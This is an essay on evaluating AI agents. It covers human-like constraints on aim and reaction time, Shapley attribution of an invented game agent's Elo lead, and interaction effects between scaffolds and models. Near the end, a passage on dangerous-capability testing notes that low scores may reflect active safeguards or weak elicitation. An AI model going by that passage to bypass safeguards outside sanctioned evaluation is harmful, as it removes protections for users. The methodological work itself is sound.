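In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 simple visual puzzles at two levels of reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run Python. People solved 73% of the puzzles.

| | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Without code | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| With code | 18.1% | 29.2% |

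More effort made no useful difference without code but added 11 points with code, probably because o3 used most of the extra effort to run more code. A study that varied effort only without code would have missed this gain.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-checking) on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. In repeated runs on one benchmark, adding self-checking to an agent that had only tools reduced its score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to an agent that also had structured reasoning barely changed the score, from 0.215 to 0.220.

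A formula that ignored these interactions and gave each component a fixed effect still accounted for 92% of the variation between the 32 combinations. An evaluator who tests only a sample of the combinations, as Bitterman suggested, could therefore use a similar formula to estimate the rest, but might miss exceptions.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent plays one-on-one matches of a shooting game against experts. The evaluator wants to know whether its strategy is better than theirs, and has decided that accurate aim and fast reactions are not part of strategy. She measures both in the experts and gives the agent their average accuracy, their average delay, or both. She then converts each win rate, p, into a lead in Elo points, as in the chess odds matches:

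lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Limits on the agent | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 382 |
| Human accuracy | 75% | 191 |
| Human delay | 80% | 241 |
| Both | 55% | 35 |

She uses Elo points because equal drops in win rate are not equal losses of strength, as in the Capture the Flag tests.

The effect of each limit depends on which one the evaluator applies first, and neither order is more correct. Limiting accuracy reduces the lead by 191 points (from 382 to 191) if she does it first, and by 206 points (from 241 to 35) if she has already added the delay. The delay reduces the lead by 141 points if it comes first and by 156 if it comes second.

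The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors, averages over all the possible orders:

accuracy's share = (191 + 206) / 2 ≈ 198

delay's share = (141 + 156) / 2 ≈ 148

These and the remaining 35 points add up to the original lead of 382, apart from rounding. By this method, superhuman accuracy accounts for about 52% of the lead, fast reactions for 39%, and everything else for 9%.

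*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which applies the method to errors in loan-loss forecasts, lists the properties that make the method attractive. The shares always add up to the total, two factors with identical effects get equal shares, and a factor that never changes the result gets a share of zero.

An average can still hide a strong interaction. In the o3 results, extra effort changed the score by −1.1 points without code and by +11.1 with it. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 5.0 points, which is not close to either. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each combination along with the shares. In the invented example, the two orders differ by only 15 points, so the average loses little information.

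A share can also be negative. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with face-to-face contacts between people. The human network scored 1.93 times as high on an index of how easily a network's structure would let group behaviour spread. Equal participation within groups accounted for 82% of the gap, but differences in how many connections members had accounted for −79%, meaning that giving the AI network the human value for connections widened the gap on average. In a match, a negative share would mean that a limit had helped the agent.

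Lu and colleagues could calculate every combination from a formula, but an evaluator has to estimate each one from a limited number of games. With 100 games per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the final 35-point lead would run from about −34 to 103, so the agent might not be ahead. With 1,000 games, it would run from about 13 to 56. The evaluator would need roughly 14,000 games per condition to show that the 15-point difference between the orders was not due to chance.

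Some studies test only one order. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI models fail at visual puzzles because they reason badly or because they misread the pictures. On one set of puzzles, a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, solved 22% by itself and 82.5% when a stronger model, GPT-4o, described the pictures for it. GPT-4o alone solved 93%. This is good evidence that misreading the pictures held LLaVA-1.5 back. But the comparison did not include GPT-4o reasoning from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. A poor result there would also have pointed to perception, while a good result would have made it much less clear how much of the gap came from perception and how much from reasoning.

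### What the last 35 points contain

The remaining 35 points include the effect of every difference that the evaluator did not limit, so they don't measure the agent's advantage in strategy alone. The agent might see more of the map, have played far more practice games, or never get tired, and the experts might be facing it for the first time. If the evaluator also restricted the agent's view and its lead fell to −20, the drop would come from removing another advantage, not from worse strategy.

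Some of the hidden differences may put the agent at a disadvantage. Suppose the evaluator imposed both limits only during the test, and retraining the agent under them raises its win rate from 55% to 65%. Its remaining lead would then be 108 points instead of 35. Before recalculating the shares, she would also need to retrain the agent under each limit separately and give an unlimited copy the same extra training.

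The figure also depends on the human accuracy and delay she chose. Suppose the experts' average delays range from 200 to 300 milliseconds and she used 250. With its accuracy held at the human level, the agent might win 62% of its games at 200 milliseconds, a lead of 85 points, and 47% at 300 milliseconds, a deficit of 21 points. She could then report that the agent is ahead of experts when its delay matches that of the fastest expert, but not when it matches that of the slowest.

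Researchers who compare coding agents have a similar problem interpreting what is left over. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) describes a statistical method for separating the language model's contribution from its scaffold's. For a particular model and scaffold, the part of the result that neither contribution explains is a mix of interaction between the two, unrecorded differences such as the number of attempts allowed, and random noise.

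To learn about strategy itself, the evaluator needs to look at how the agent wins. Beger and colleagues asked models and people to explain the rule behind each puzzle as well as solve it. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead sorted the rarest colour codes by number and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. On text puzzles, o3 scored up to 77.1%, but the best models' rules used the intended concepts much less often than people's did. On picture puzzles, the models often found the intended rule but failed to draw the answer. Scores alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text puzzles and understated it on picture puzzles.

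For the shooting game, the evaluator could pause matches at important moments and have experts rate both players' plans without telling them which player was the agent. If the agent's plans were no better than the human players', the last 35 points would probably have another cause.

### How constraints fail

A limit that matches people on average can still leave the agent superhuman in the moments that decide games, as the cap on AlphaStar's actions did. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent with people in those moments, and should match the spread of human delays as well as their average, as *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* does.

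A limit can also remove part of the skill being tested. A blindfold, for example, prevents a partially sighted athlete from using her remaining sight, which she has trained herself to use. One way to check for this is to impose the same limit on people of different ability, an inference from Lovett's advice about extra time in examinations. If professionals normally beat amateurs 95% of the time, but only 70% when both sides play with an added delay, the delay has removed much of what makes the professionals better and would probably hide the same kind of skill in an agent. If the professionals still win 94% of the time, the delay has left most of their skill intact.

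The evaluator can also mistake an agent's unfamiliarity with a constraint for dependence on what it restricts. To avoid this, she can plot the agent's win rate against the amount of retraining and continue retraining until the win rate levels off. If she has to stop earlier, she should report that it was still rising.

A limit may be most misleading when the evaluator adjusts it until the match is close, because it then works as a handicap. To prevent this, the evaluator should base the limit on separate measurements of people and fix it before the first match.

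Limits can become outdated too. Mann and Ravensbergen recommend repeating classification research from time to time, because a new system changes who takes part. An evaluator has to repeat the measurements when a developer updates the agent or human players find new ways to beat it.

### When to leave the system unconstrained

An evaluator who wants to know what a deployed system could do should not impose limits that the system will not face in use. In the worked example, a tournament organiser deciding whether to admit the agent needs to know that it wins 90% of its games. If the tournament will impose a human-like delay, the relevant figure is 80%. The 55% result helps explain where the agent's lead comes from, which the organiser may not need to know.

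The same principle applies to tools. Khoeurn and colleagues accept that simply removing a tool is the right test if a company plans to remove it without replacing it. The company does not need to know whether losing the translator or losing the names would hurt the agent's performance.

In tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and weak testing methods can limit a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues note that a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw out its full ability, or that its safeguards were active. Some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which could understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed them. An evaluator estimating the worst case should therefore test the model without its safeguards and with the tools an attacker could obtain, and report its best result as well as its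 average.

Even when they test a system without limits, researchers must decide what counts as the system. In para-cycling, athletes with vision impairment ride a tandem with a sighted guide who also pedals. Mann and Ravensbergen suggest measuring the athlete's own contribution by using the same guide for everyone, or by testing the athlete alone on a stationary bicycle. *Model or Scaffold?* similarly recommends running every new language model in the same reference scaffold to compare the models themselves. Somebody choosing a coding agent should instead test the model in the scaffold they intend to use. The paper's method could predict the score of a new pairing only to within 4 to 7 percentage points, even with earlier results for both the model and the scaffold.
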